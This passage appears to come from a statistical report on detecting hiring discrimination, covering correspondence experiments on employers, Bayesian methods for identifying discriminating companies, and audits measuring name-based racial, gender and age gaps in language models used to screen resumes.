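Submitting more resumes under the same names doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of names. Suppose acceptance rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With five names in each of two groups, the choice of names alone gives the estimated gap a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63 points, even with unlimited resumes. That is almost as large as the 0.67-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in Gemma-4-31B. With 50 names in each group, the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

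### Signals that remain without a name

Applicants also reveal their backgrounds through how they write and what they mention. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues as evidence that language models respond more favorably to a group when the text names it openly than when it signals the group indirectly. Those results concern older models, but the distinction still matters for audits because a model that treats names fairly may not treat a cover letter in African American English fairly.

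A resume can suggest an applicant's ethnicity and gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on resumes without names in Singapore. They wrote one resume for each of 100 job advertisements, then made 40 versions of each that differed only in the languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. These details suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might list Malay as a language and volunteer at a mosque, and a male applicant might build computers as a hobby.

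The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly from these details. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often its labels for that group are right. The average score across the four ethnic groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997, depending on the model.

To see which details mattered, the researchers removed them one category at a time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the details and almost as well with only the languages left. When the researchers removed the languages too, the score fell to 0.130, close to the 0.1 a model would get by assigning everyone to the same group. Hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender.

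These details also affected the decisions. The models compared each version with the original resume in one test and scored the resumes separately in another. Overall, they favored resumes with details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably make it fairer and sometimes increased the differences.

The study probably overstates how easily a model could identify applicants from ordinary resumes, because the researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details. Some of the preference may also reflect a language's usefulness, since a language can signal a skill as well as ethnicity, just as the names can signal both race and class. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as an advantage in Singapore, where about three quarters of residents are Chinese.

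### What removing names achieves

If an employer removes names everywhere they appear, they can no longer affect the screening decision, whether the model favors white names, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, or Black names, as Gemma-4-31B did.

Once an employer removes names from applications, a name-swapping test can detect only random variation in the model's answers. An auditor then has to vary the remaining signals, such as languages and clubs. The employer could remove those too, but it would lose information about skills and experience that some applicants want it to consider.

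Removing names also doesn't change a rule such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, or prevent discrimination at the interview. Fryer and Levitt observe that an applicant may even be worse off if a discriminatory employer learns her race only at the interview, since she may miss work to attend and still have little chance of an offer.

The employer needs to compare selection rates by group to find out whether any of these problems remain, so it can't delete all information about group membership. It can ask applicants to report their race and gender voluntarily and store the answers where neither the model nor the recruiter will see them.

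## From an average gap to a finding about one employer

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, applicants with white names received callbacks about three percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. That average could arise if every employer had a gap of three points, or if nine employers in ten treated both groups alike and the rest had a gap of 30 points. In the second case, a regulator could do a lot of good by finding the employers that discriminate, but the average doesn't identify them.

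The employer's own decisions may not reveal much either. Most employers in the experiment received two applications with white names and two with Black names. Suppose one of them called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant. There are six ways to choose two applicants out of four, so an employer who ignored the names and called back two would choose these two one time in six. This is the strongest evidence of discrimination against Black applicants that four such applications can provide, so an exact test at the 5% level could never identify an individual employer as discriminating against them.

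More applications would help. If an employer ignored the names and called five applicants out of ten, it would choose all five white applicants only once in 252 times. But an employer, unlike a screening model, can't handle hundreds of test applications for one vacancy.

### Using the other employers as evidence

Kline and Walters learn more from a few applications by treating a correspondence experiment as a collection of small experiments, one for each job. The results across all the jobs show how common discrimination is, which helps to interpret the results for any one job.

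They assume that each job has a callback probability for each group, and they define a job as discriminatory if the two probabilities differ. Suppose one job calls back 50% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. The probability that it calls both white applicants and neither Black applicant is 0.5² × 0.9², or about 20%. For a job that calls back 30% of each group, the probability of the same result is 0.3² × 0.7², or about 4%.

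This record therefore makes it more likely that the job discriminates, but how likely depends on how many jobs do. If one job in ten discriminates in this way and the rest treat both groups alike, 34% of the jobs with this record discriminate. If half of all jobs discriminate in this way, the figure is 82%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(D | c_w, c_b) = P(c_w, c_b | D) × P(D) / P(c_w, c_b)

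Here D means that the job discriminates, and c_w and c_b are the numbers of white and Black applicants who got callbacks. To find the probability that a job with a given record discriminates, we multiply the share of all jobs that discriminate by the probability that a discriminating job produces this record, then divide by the share of all jobs that produce it. This is called a posterior probability because it takes the evidence into account. The share of all jobs that discriminate matters because if none did, even the most suspicious record would be a coincidence, and if all did, a regulator wouldn't need the records to identify them.

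The calculation also assumes that an employer judges each application independently of the others. This assumption would be wrong if employers stopped calling after the first good applicant or noticed the experiment halfway through. Kline and Walters looked for such effects in two later experiments. In the American experiment, by John Nunley and colleagues (2015), the racial mix of the other applications to a job did not significantly affect an applicant's chances. In the Mexico City experiment, later applications did not do significantly worse than earlier ones.

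### How many jobs discriminate

Nobody can directly observe the share of jobs for which employers discriminate, but sending several applications to the same job provides clues. If white applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had had the same 9.4% chance of a callback at every job, employers would have called back both white applicants for fewer than 1% of jobs. Kline and Walters's estimates imply that they did so for nearly 5%, so callback probabilities must have varied widely between jobs. The same reasoning shows that the gap between white and Black applicants' callback probabilities also varied, with an average of three percentage points and a standard deviation of about eight.

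Four applications per job are too few to reveal the whole distribution, so Kline and Walters calculate the smallest share of discriminating jobs that could explain the results. Among jobs that called back exactly two of the four applicants, one in six, or 16.7%, would have called only the two Black applicants if no jobs discriminated. Kline and Walters's figures imply that only 10.3% did. Nondiscriminating jobs can therefore have made up at most 10.3 / 16.7, or 62%, of this group. A more complex calculation using the results from all jobs lowers that maximum to 56%.

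Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an early draft of the study, apply Bayes' rule to this figure. Of the jobs with two callbacks, 34% called both white applicants. The share of those jobs that did not discriminate is at most

1/6 × 0.56 / 0.34 ≈ 0.27.

So at least 73% of them discriminated, or 72% in the revised version. The table gives the revised results for three experiments.

| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Share of all jobs that discriminated | Share among jobs with a suspicious record |
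|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 1,112 | 4 | At least 13% | At least 72% of those that called both white applicants and neither Black one |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2,305 | 4 | At least 17% | At least 85% of those with the same record |
| Mexico City | 799 | 8 | At least 14% against men and 6% against women | At least 97% of those that called all four women and no men |

An employer that calls back equal numbers of Black and white applicants in an audit may still discriminate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers discriminated in at least 21% of the jobs for which they called back all four applicants, two white and two Black. An employer that calls back every white applicant and 70% of Black applicants will call back both Black applicants about half the time.

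The minimum shares are less certain than "at least" suggests. In the Nunley data, Kline and Walters first calculated a minimum of 36% of all jobs, including 15% that favored Black names. The evidence for jobs that favored Black names was weak enough to be due to chance, so they set it aside and arrived at 17%.

They also fitted a simpler model to the same data, in which some jobs do not discriminate and the rest all discriminate to the same degree. The estimated share of discriminating jobs was again about 17%. But among jobs that called both white applicants and neither Black applicant, the estimated share was only 62%, well below the supposed minimum of 85%. That minimum is itself an estimate, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

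### What ten applications can detect

With four applications per job, a regulator who investigates only when the posterior probability of discrimination exceeds 80% will almost never investigate. Using their simpler model, Kline and Walters calculated that with ten applications per job, the same regulator would investigate about 7% of the jobs that discriminate and fewer than 0.2% of those that don't.

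The figure of 0.2% is the maximum share of non-discriminating jobs that the regulator would investigate by mistake. The share of her investigations that target the wrong employer can be much higher. Suppose she tests 10,000 jobs, of which 1,700 discriminate. She would correctly investigate about 120 of those 1,700 and mistakenly investigate up to 17 of the other 8,300. Up to 12% of her investigations would therefore be mistaken, a percentage called the false discovery rate.

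She would also miss more than nine in ten of the jobs where the employer discriminates. Many employers call back few applicants of either group, and when an employer rejects all ten applications for a job, she learns nothing about how it would have treated a stronger applicant.

The regulator could detect almost 10% of discriminating jobs by giving the five Black applicants strong resumes and the five white applicants weak ones. If an employer still preferred the white applicants, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. But race and resume quality would vary together, so the regulator could interpret the results only if an earlier randomized experiment had shown how much employers care about quality.

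When few employers discriminate, most accusations based on an ordinary significance test can be false. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 employers discriminate, and a test at the 1% level detects half of them. It would correctly identify 50 employers and wrongly accuse 99 others, so two thirds of the accusations would be false. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Supplement to “Reasonable Doubt”*, prove that the share of false accusations approaches 100% as discrimination becomes rarer. The regulator can limit that share by investigating only employers whose posterior probability of discriminating is above 80%. No more than 20% of her investigations should then be mistaken, provided that she has estimated the prevalence of discrimination correctly.

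The problem is serious even when discrimination is fairly common. In the Nunley experiment, if a rule flagged 1% of nondiscriminating jobs, a posterior probability of discrimination of only 33% would be enough to flag a job, and most of the resulting investigations would be mistaken.

### Up to a thousand applications per company

Researchers can send only a few fictitious applications to a single vacancy, but a large company has many vacancies. Kline, Rose and Walters used this in the experiment they describe in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 84,000 applications to 108 companies, mostly from the Fortune 500. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent each job up to four pairs of applications over several days. A company could therefore receive 1,000 applications, but no one manager was likely to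 see more than eight.

Overall, companies contacted 25.1% of white applicants and 23.0% of Black applicants within 30 days, an average gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap at any one company is much less certain. Judging by the precision of the overall estimate, a gap based on 1,000 applications has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If a company's true gap matched the average, the measured gap would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

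Chance also makes companies look more different than they are, so Kline and colleagues corrected for it as they did when comparing names. For example, if the measured gaps had a standard deviation of 2.4 points and chance contributed 1.5, the true standard deviation would be √(2.4² − 1.5²), or about 1.9. Their actual estimate was also 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap.

The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Discrimination was about as concentrated among the companies studied as income is among American households. Companies' gaps also persisted across the five waves of the experiment and across states, which suggests they reflected something about the company rather than a few local managers.

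Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

Industry explained about half of the variation between companies in both racial and gender gaps. Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors, and at those with more centralized recruiting. They varied little with the outside software that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. The experiment ended in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so this result is weak evidence about today's screening models.

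Kline and colleagues then asked which companies discriminated at all. When they limited the false discovery rate to 5%, they identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. On average, about one of these findings should be wrong. The 5% applies to the list as a whole, so the evidence may be weaker for the last company to make the list than for the first. Together, the 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

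With the same limit, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. They estimate that fewer companies discriminate by gender than by race, so by Bayes' rule they need stronger evidence to conclude that a particular company discriminates by gender.

Even a correct finding about a company doesn't show what happened at a particular branch. Kline and colleagues estimate that there was discrimination in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies. For a company with 125 jobs in the experiment, that means discrimination in at least 25 counties, a nationwide pattern. But many of its branches could still have treated both groups alike.

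### Grades instead of ranks

Many readers of such results want to know which company is worst, but if every company were ranked, chance would determine much of the order. Kline and colleagues therefore graded 97 of the companies in their report card and allowed many to share a grade.

To decide whether two companies should get different grades, they start with the posterior probability π that the first company discriminates more than the second. Suppose that putting the two in the right order earns λ points, putting them in the wrong order costs one point, and a tie earns nothing. Giving the first company the worse grade is worthwhile if

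λπ − (1 − π) > 0, or π > 1 / (1 + λ).

If λ is 1, a probability just above 50% is enough to separate two companies, and nearly every company gets its own rank. Kline and colleagues chose a λ of one quarter, which counts a mistake four times as heavily as a correct ordering. Two companies then get different grades only if the probability is above 80%.

These comparisons can conflict. Suppose there is a 92% probability that company A discriminates more than company C, but only a 76% probability that A discriminates more than B, and likewise that B discriminates more than C. Taken separately, the comparisons would give A and B the same grade, B and C the same grade, and A a worse grade than C. No set of grades can satisfy all three, so the procedure grades all the companies together, choosing the consistent set of grades with the best expected score.

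Kline and colleagues graded the companies by the proportional difference between their contact rates for white and Black applicants. They did this once using only each company's own results and once also accounting for its industry.

| | Company results only | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Average gap at companies with the worst grade | 24% | 23% |
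| Variation between companies that the grades explain | 25% | 70% |
| Expected rank correlation with the true order | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Pairs of companies in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |

The error rates in the last row look low partly because two companies with the same grade can't be in the wrong order. The rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so we can calculate how many pairs are tied. Using only company results, about 25% of pairs are in the right order, 4% are in the wrong order and 71% are tied. When two companies have different grades, their order is wrong about one time in seven. With industry included, only 43% of pairs are tied, and the order of the rest is wrong about one time in ten.

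### What probability is enough?

A regulator can choose a threshold for investigations in the same way. Let B be the benefit of investigating an employer who discriminates, and H the harm of investigating one who doesn't. An investigation is worthwhile if πB > (1 − π)H, where π is now the posterior probability that the employer discriminates, so π must exceed H / (B + H). The threshold is 50% if the harm and the benefit are equal, 80% if the harm is four times as large, and 95% if it is 19 times as large.

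In Kline and Walters's version, the benefit also grows with the strength of the discrimination. A regulator with a small budget might reasonably prefer to investigate an employer with an 80% chance of a large gap over one with a 95% chance of a trivial gap. They also consider a regulator who doesn't trust their statistical model and wants to guard against the worst case the data allow. In their example, her threshold rises only from 80% to 83%. The difference would be larger if the original threshold were low, such as 40%.

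A threshold of 50% or even lower seems defensible for an investigation, because the employer can still explain its decisions and produce its records, and the regulator can drop the case. The EEOC already relies on its staff's judgment to decide which complaints to pursue, and a posterior probability could inform that judgment. But investigations are expensive for both sides, and a regulator who can afford only a few should start with the strongest cases.

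A public accusation should meet a higher threshold because it is harder to take back. Customers and job seekers may react before the company can answer. At a threshold of 80%, as many as one in five accusations could be false, so 95% seems a more reasonable minimum. The accuser should also publish the estimated gap and its margin of error.

The 80% in the report card concerns whether one company discriminates more than another. It isn't a threshold for accusing a company of discrimination, and a poor grade doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the company discriminates.

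### Naming the companies

The 2022 study did not grade individual companies by name. In a 2023 draft of the report card, Kline and colleagues wrote that they planned to release the names after peer review. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 named all 97 companies it graded.

Readers may take uncertain estimates as facts, a concern Kline and colleagues share. They note that people without statistical training find estimates and standard errors hard to interpret and may react too strongly or too weakly. The report card therefore gives each company a broad grade and a range of uncertainty. This is a sensible compromise, although a newspaper reader may remember only the grade.

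Companies could object more strongly to the grades that take industry into account. These grades are more accurate on average, but they judge a company partly by what its competitors do, so a company in an industry with large gaps may get a worse grade than its own results would justify. An employer makes a similar inference when he assumes the worst about an applicant because of her group. For a public accusation, the grades based only on a company's own results are fairer, even though they single out far fewer companies.

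The results were also three years old when the names appeared, and a company may have changed its recruiters or software in the meantime. The experiment covered only employers' first contact with applicants for entry-level jobs, so a company with a good grade may still discriminate when it hires managers. Kline and colleagues say explicitly that the grades are not a legal assessment that any company broke the law.

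Kline and colleagues argue for naming companies mainly because the public has little reliable information about which employers discriminate. Enforcement is slow and expensive, and many companies fail to comply even after a fine. They expect that employees, customers and executives may react to the names faster than regulators do. Job seekers could avoid the companies with the worst grades, and those companies could copy the recruiting practices of the 11 that received the best grade once the grading took industry into account.

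This prediction is plausible, but the report card can't test it, because all the applications went out before anyone knew the grades. Sending a new round of applications to the same companies would show whether their gaps have shrunk since 2021. To attribute any improvement to publicity, researchers would also need to compare these companies with similar ones that nobody had named.

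## What paired tests of language models have found

When a language model replaces the employer in a correspondence experiment, a researcher can use identical applications in each pair and repeat the test thousands of times at little cost. Gao and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's callback gap with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the standard error for a single company in Kline and colleagues' experiment on large American employers.

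Chance therefore matters much less, but it is harder to tell whether the test resembles real use. The employers who received Bertrand and Mullainathan's resumes had real vacancies. In most tests of models, the researcher invents the employer as well as the applicants, by writing the instructions and deciding what counts as a callback. The result applies to one model under those instructions, and a company that gives the same model different instructions may see a different gap between groups.

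A single model can also serve many employers. Racial gaps varied widely between the companies that Kline and colleagues tested, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one company could still find a fairer one. If companies rely on similar models, they may all reject the same applicant. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested for this in models from ten developers. Each model chose between two candidates for the same job, 20 times per pair. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate in fewer than half of the trials.

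By this measure, the models excluded 17.3% of candidates. If they had decided independently and each had turned down half of the candidates, the figure would have been about 1%. The same models excluded 5.6% before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text (the base model) into an assistant that follows instructions. Bone and colleagues think the models agree mainly because post-training makes them better at judging qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications.

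### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models the same entry-level job postings from large American companies and pairs of profiles. Each model answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs that differed in race. Each model except Grok 4.1 Fast also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. In the table, a positive gap favors white or male names and a negative one favors Black or female names. The last two columns come from the race test.

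| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Callback rate | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 91% | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 25% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 48% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 42% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 46% | 4.1% |
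| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53 | 52% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 | 40% | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68 | 13% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 44% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | – | 58% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 49% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 78% | 7.4% |
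| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 53% | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 65% | 5.9% |

The release dates come from Gao and colleagues. Their date for Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to be a year too early, but this doesn't affect the pattern.

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names. All 13 later models leaned the other way, and for seven of them the gap is too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for testing many models. Those seven gaps range from 0.61 to 3.01 points.

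The gender results look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap, at 5.8 points. It accepted only about a quarter of all applications, so it accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men.

A name can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers for the two names in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Its average gap is close to zero because 871 of these pairs favored the white name and 904 favored the Black name. Either the name changed decisions in both directions, or the model's answers varied for reasons unrelated to the name. Repeat runs under the same name would help to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues report none.

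They also report that models that favor white names tend to favor men, and suggest that a common cause in training shifts both preferences. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation between the two gaps in their results is only about 0.3 across the 13 models and disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, the size of the racial gap is almost unrelated to the size of the gender gap.

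Differences in acceptance rates also weaken the comparison between 2023 and later years. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applications, while most later models accepted between 40% and 65%. Heckman's objection to experiments on employers applies here too. If a model's assessments vary more for Black names than for white ones, a lenient threshold favors white names and a strict one favors Black names. This could account for part of the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and the other models, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since GLM-5.1 accepted 65% of applications and still favored Black names.

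The test was also simpler than real screening. The prompt named the job but listed no requirements, and its wording never changed. Gao and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the intermediate text a model can write before it answers. The models they tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all smaller or cheaper ones, although an employer with thousands of applications might choose these too. The results for GPT-oss-120b deserve less weight, because its callback rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

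### Earlier tests pointed in both directions

Two years earlier, one of the best-known tests had found a strong preference for white names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to more than 500 real resumes, compared each resume with job descriptions, and selected the most similar 10%.

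The 27 tests covered every combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9%, and women's names in 11.1%. When both candidates were men, white names had the advantage in every test.

These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure how large the advantage was. With more than three million comparisons between resumes and job descriptions, even a small advantage can be statistically significant.

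The result also depended on how common the names were. For the main test, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, the direction reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

The main test comes closer to what applicants would experience, because real white applicants tend to have names that are more common in text. The version with equally common names better separates the effect of race from the effect of a name's rarity, and it provides no evidence that these models prefer white names as such.

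In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on a more realistic task. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used applications from 801 people who had submitted a resume and recorded answers to interview questions. The models used both to rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

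The researchers first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants using impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by another's. If only applicants with a 5 moved on, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants more often, and if a 3 was enough, the selection rates were nearly equal. The ratios for cutoffs of 5 and 4 had wide margins of error.

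The sample was too small. About 360 of the applicants were Black and 310 were white. If the model gave a 5 to exactly a quarter of each group, the impact ratio would be 1, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to 1.30. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign, so the data couldn't distinguish equal rates from a disparity of that size. For the roughly 80 Hispanic applicants, the interval would run from 0.65 to 1.53. Even a precise ratio couldn't separate bias from differences in qualifications.

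Gaebler and colleagues then ran a paired test on the same applications. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than white ones. The racial differences were smaller in models from the French company Mistral.

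The researchers tested GPT-3.5 to see whether this pattern depended on details of the task. It persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not matching teachers to the district's students.

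In another large study, An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 resumes. The model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Reporting race and gender separately, as Gao and colleagues do, can understate such a penalty. If a model penalizes Black men but treats Black women like white women, the average racial gap will be only half as large as the penalty.

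### Higher pay for men, more interviews for women

All these tests measured who gets selected. Keita and colleagues also asked models what an applicant should earn. They took 2,484 anonymous resumes from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

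In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions. The difference ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or from $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling the models to base their estimate only on the name widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. Assigning the models the role of a fairness-trained expert didn't consistently narrow the gap.

Keita and colleagues gave the two versions of each resume different stereotypical descriptions as well as different names and pronouns, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate the two effects, they combined each set of names and pronouns with each set of descriptions for 300 of the resumes. One comparison changes only the name, title and pronouns, and the other changes only the descriptions. The table shows how much the male name or the male descriptions raised the estimate, and "n.s." marks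 effects too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Male name, recruiter | Male wording, recruiter | Male name, senior expert | Male wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | +1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (n.s.) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (n.s.) | +2.85% |

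The wording raised the estimate in every case, while the name had a clear effect in only half of them. In those cases, the name accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap. Part of the wording effect may be reasonable, since phrases such as "business leader" can describe experience that commands higher pay. An employer who removed only the names would not change the part of the gap that comes from wording.

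These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model can favor women in one task and men in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted women's applications about two percentage points more often than men's, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' recruiter test estimated a salary about 1.5% higher under a man's name. An employer who used such a model at both stages might invite more women to interviews and then offer them lower salaries than men.

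The exact percentages may not apply to current models, because OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, which was in the main test, and the other models are old by late-2026 standards. Keita and colleagues found less consistent differences by race, which are also harder to interpret. When asked to identify an applicant's group, the models recognized almost all the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions but only 8% of the white ones. For most of the other white versions, they answered that they couldn't tell. A comparison between Black and white versions may therefore partly measure how a model treats applicants whose background is obvious.

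The models also listed ten suitable jobs for each applicant, and the lists for the male and female versions of a resume had few titles in common. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the same prompt overlapped no more than a man's list and a woman's list did, which suggests that the low overlap is not strong evidence of stereotyping. Male versions did have a managerial job at the top slightly more often, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

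### Scores that change without favoring a group

Some employers use a model to summarize resumes and leave the decision to a recruiter or another model. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly one million such summaries. Four models summarized resumes of synthetic applicants under names from eight groups defined by race and gender. Each summary had three sentences about the applicant's experience and a fourth about how well that experience suited the job.

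The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed noticeably. In one case, the summary said an applicant for a chief executive's job had "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but listed "staff management" when it was a Black man's, which sounds more like proven experience.

To see whether such differences matter, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the applicants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the eight versions of an applicant were at least two points apart in 5.4% of cases when it read the full resume, and in 14% when it read only the fourth sentence of the summary. For Google's Gemma, the share rose from 8.1% to 20.6%.

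Yet when GPT-4o-mini scored the fourth sentence, no group did significantly better or worse on average, so comparing group averages would not reveal that an individual applicant's score could change by two points or more.

The name was often not the main reason for these differences, however. Nghiem and colleagues ran every request twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording of the fourth sentence changed sharply between names, it also changed sharply between two runs with the same name. Many of these summaries were therefore unstable regardless of the name, and similar instability may explain the balanced splits in GPT-5.4-mini's decisions. The instability still matters to applicants, because an arbitrary rejection harms them as much as a discriminatory one. An employer can detect much of it by running applications twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

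*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, examined whether names also affect a chatbot's answers outside job applications. Most ordinary conversations don't end in an acceptance or a rejection, so its results can't confirm or contradict a callback gap.

### Why the direction may have changed

Gao and colleagues think post-training explains the change of direction. They think early models reproduced a preference for white names from their training text, later post-training overcorrected so that models favored Black names, and better methods are now bringing models back to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names, so models in general have not returned to neutral.

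The account also rests on a single model from 2023, and other tests of older models don't fit it well. Gaebler and colleagues found that the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. They found the same general pattern across their other models, which included several from 2023, such as Claude 2. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two resume tests of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found none. Both used the same version of the model, so differences in training can't explain the disagreement, which probably comes from the resumes, names or instructions.

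*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study of teaching applications, also suggests, as a hypothesis, that post-training is the cause. Researchers can test this by comparing a model with its base model, since the two differ only in post-training.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made this comparison for ten pairs of models. Each model chose between two resumes that differed in qualifications and stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status outright. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the choice:

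log(P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)) = Σ β × (difference between *i* and *j* in each characteristic)

A positive β for Black candidates means that a model selects them more often than equally qualified white candidates. Post-training raised this β by 0.077, an increase of 413%. The percentage is large because β started close to zero. These figures imply that, when choosing between equally qualified Black and white candidates, the base models picked the Black candidate about 50.5% of the time and the post-trained models about 52.4%. For women, the share rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%. Post-training also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

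Part of this increase probably has little to do with race or gender. The base models barely responded to qualifications, and when a model's answers are close to random, every β is small. As post-training made the choices less random, the weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. Relative to those weights, the advantage of Black and female candidates grew by a tenth to a half, and the disability penalty shrank. An applicant may reasonably care more about the absolute effect, which increased for all three groups.

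The base models in this study already slightly favored Black and female candidates. This doesn't fit the idea that models learn a preference for white men from their training text and lose it in post-training. But these base models are much newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, whose base model the study did not include, so the idea may still be right for models from 2023.

Bone and colleagues ran a similar comparison using names instead of stated race and found much weaker effects. On average, post-training increased the callback rate by about 1.5 points for Black names relative to white names, and 1.1 points for women's names relative to men's. Nearly all of the racial shift came from two of the ten models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their base versions chose candidates with Black names 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than candidates with white names, and post-training brought both gaps close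 to zero.

The contrast between the two studies may come from how they signaled race. A model that has learned to be careful about race may react more strongly to the words "Black or African American" than to a name. Neither study used both signals on the same resumes, which would have tested this directly.

Bone and colleagues found a more consistent shift against older applicants. Post-training lowered their callback rate by 3.6 points relative to younger applicants. The shift was negative in eight of the ten models, so post-training doesn't favor every group that the law protects.
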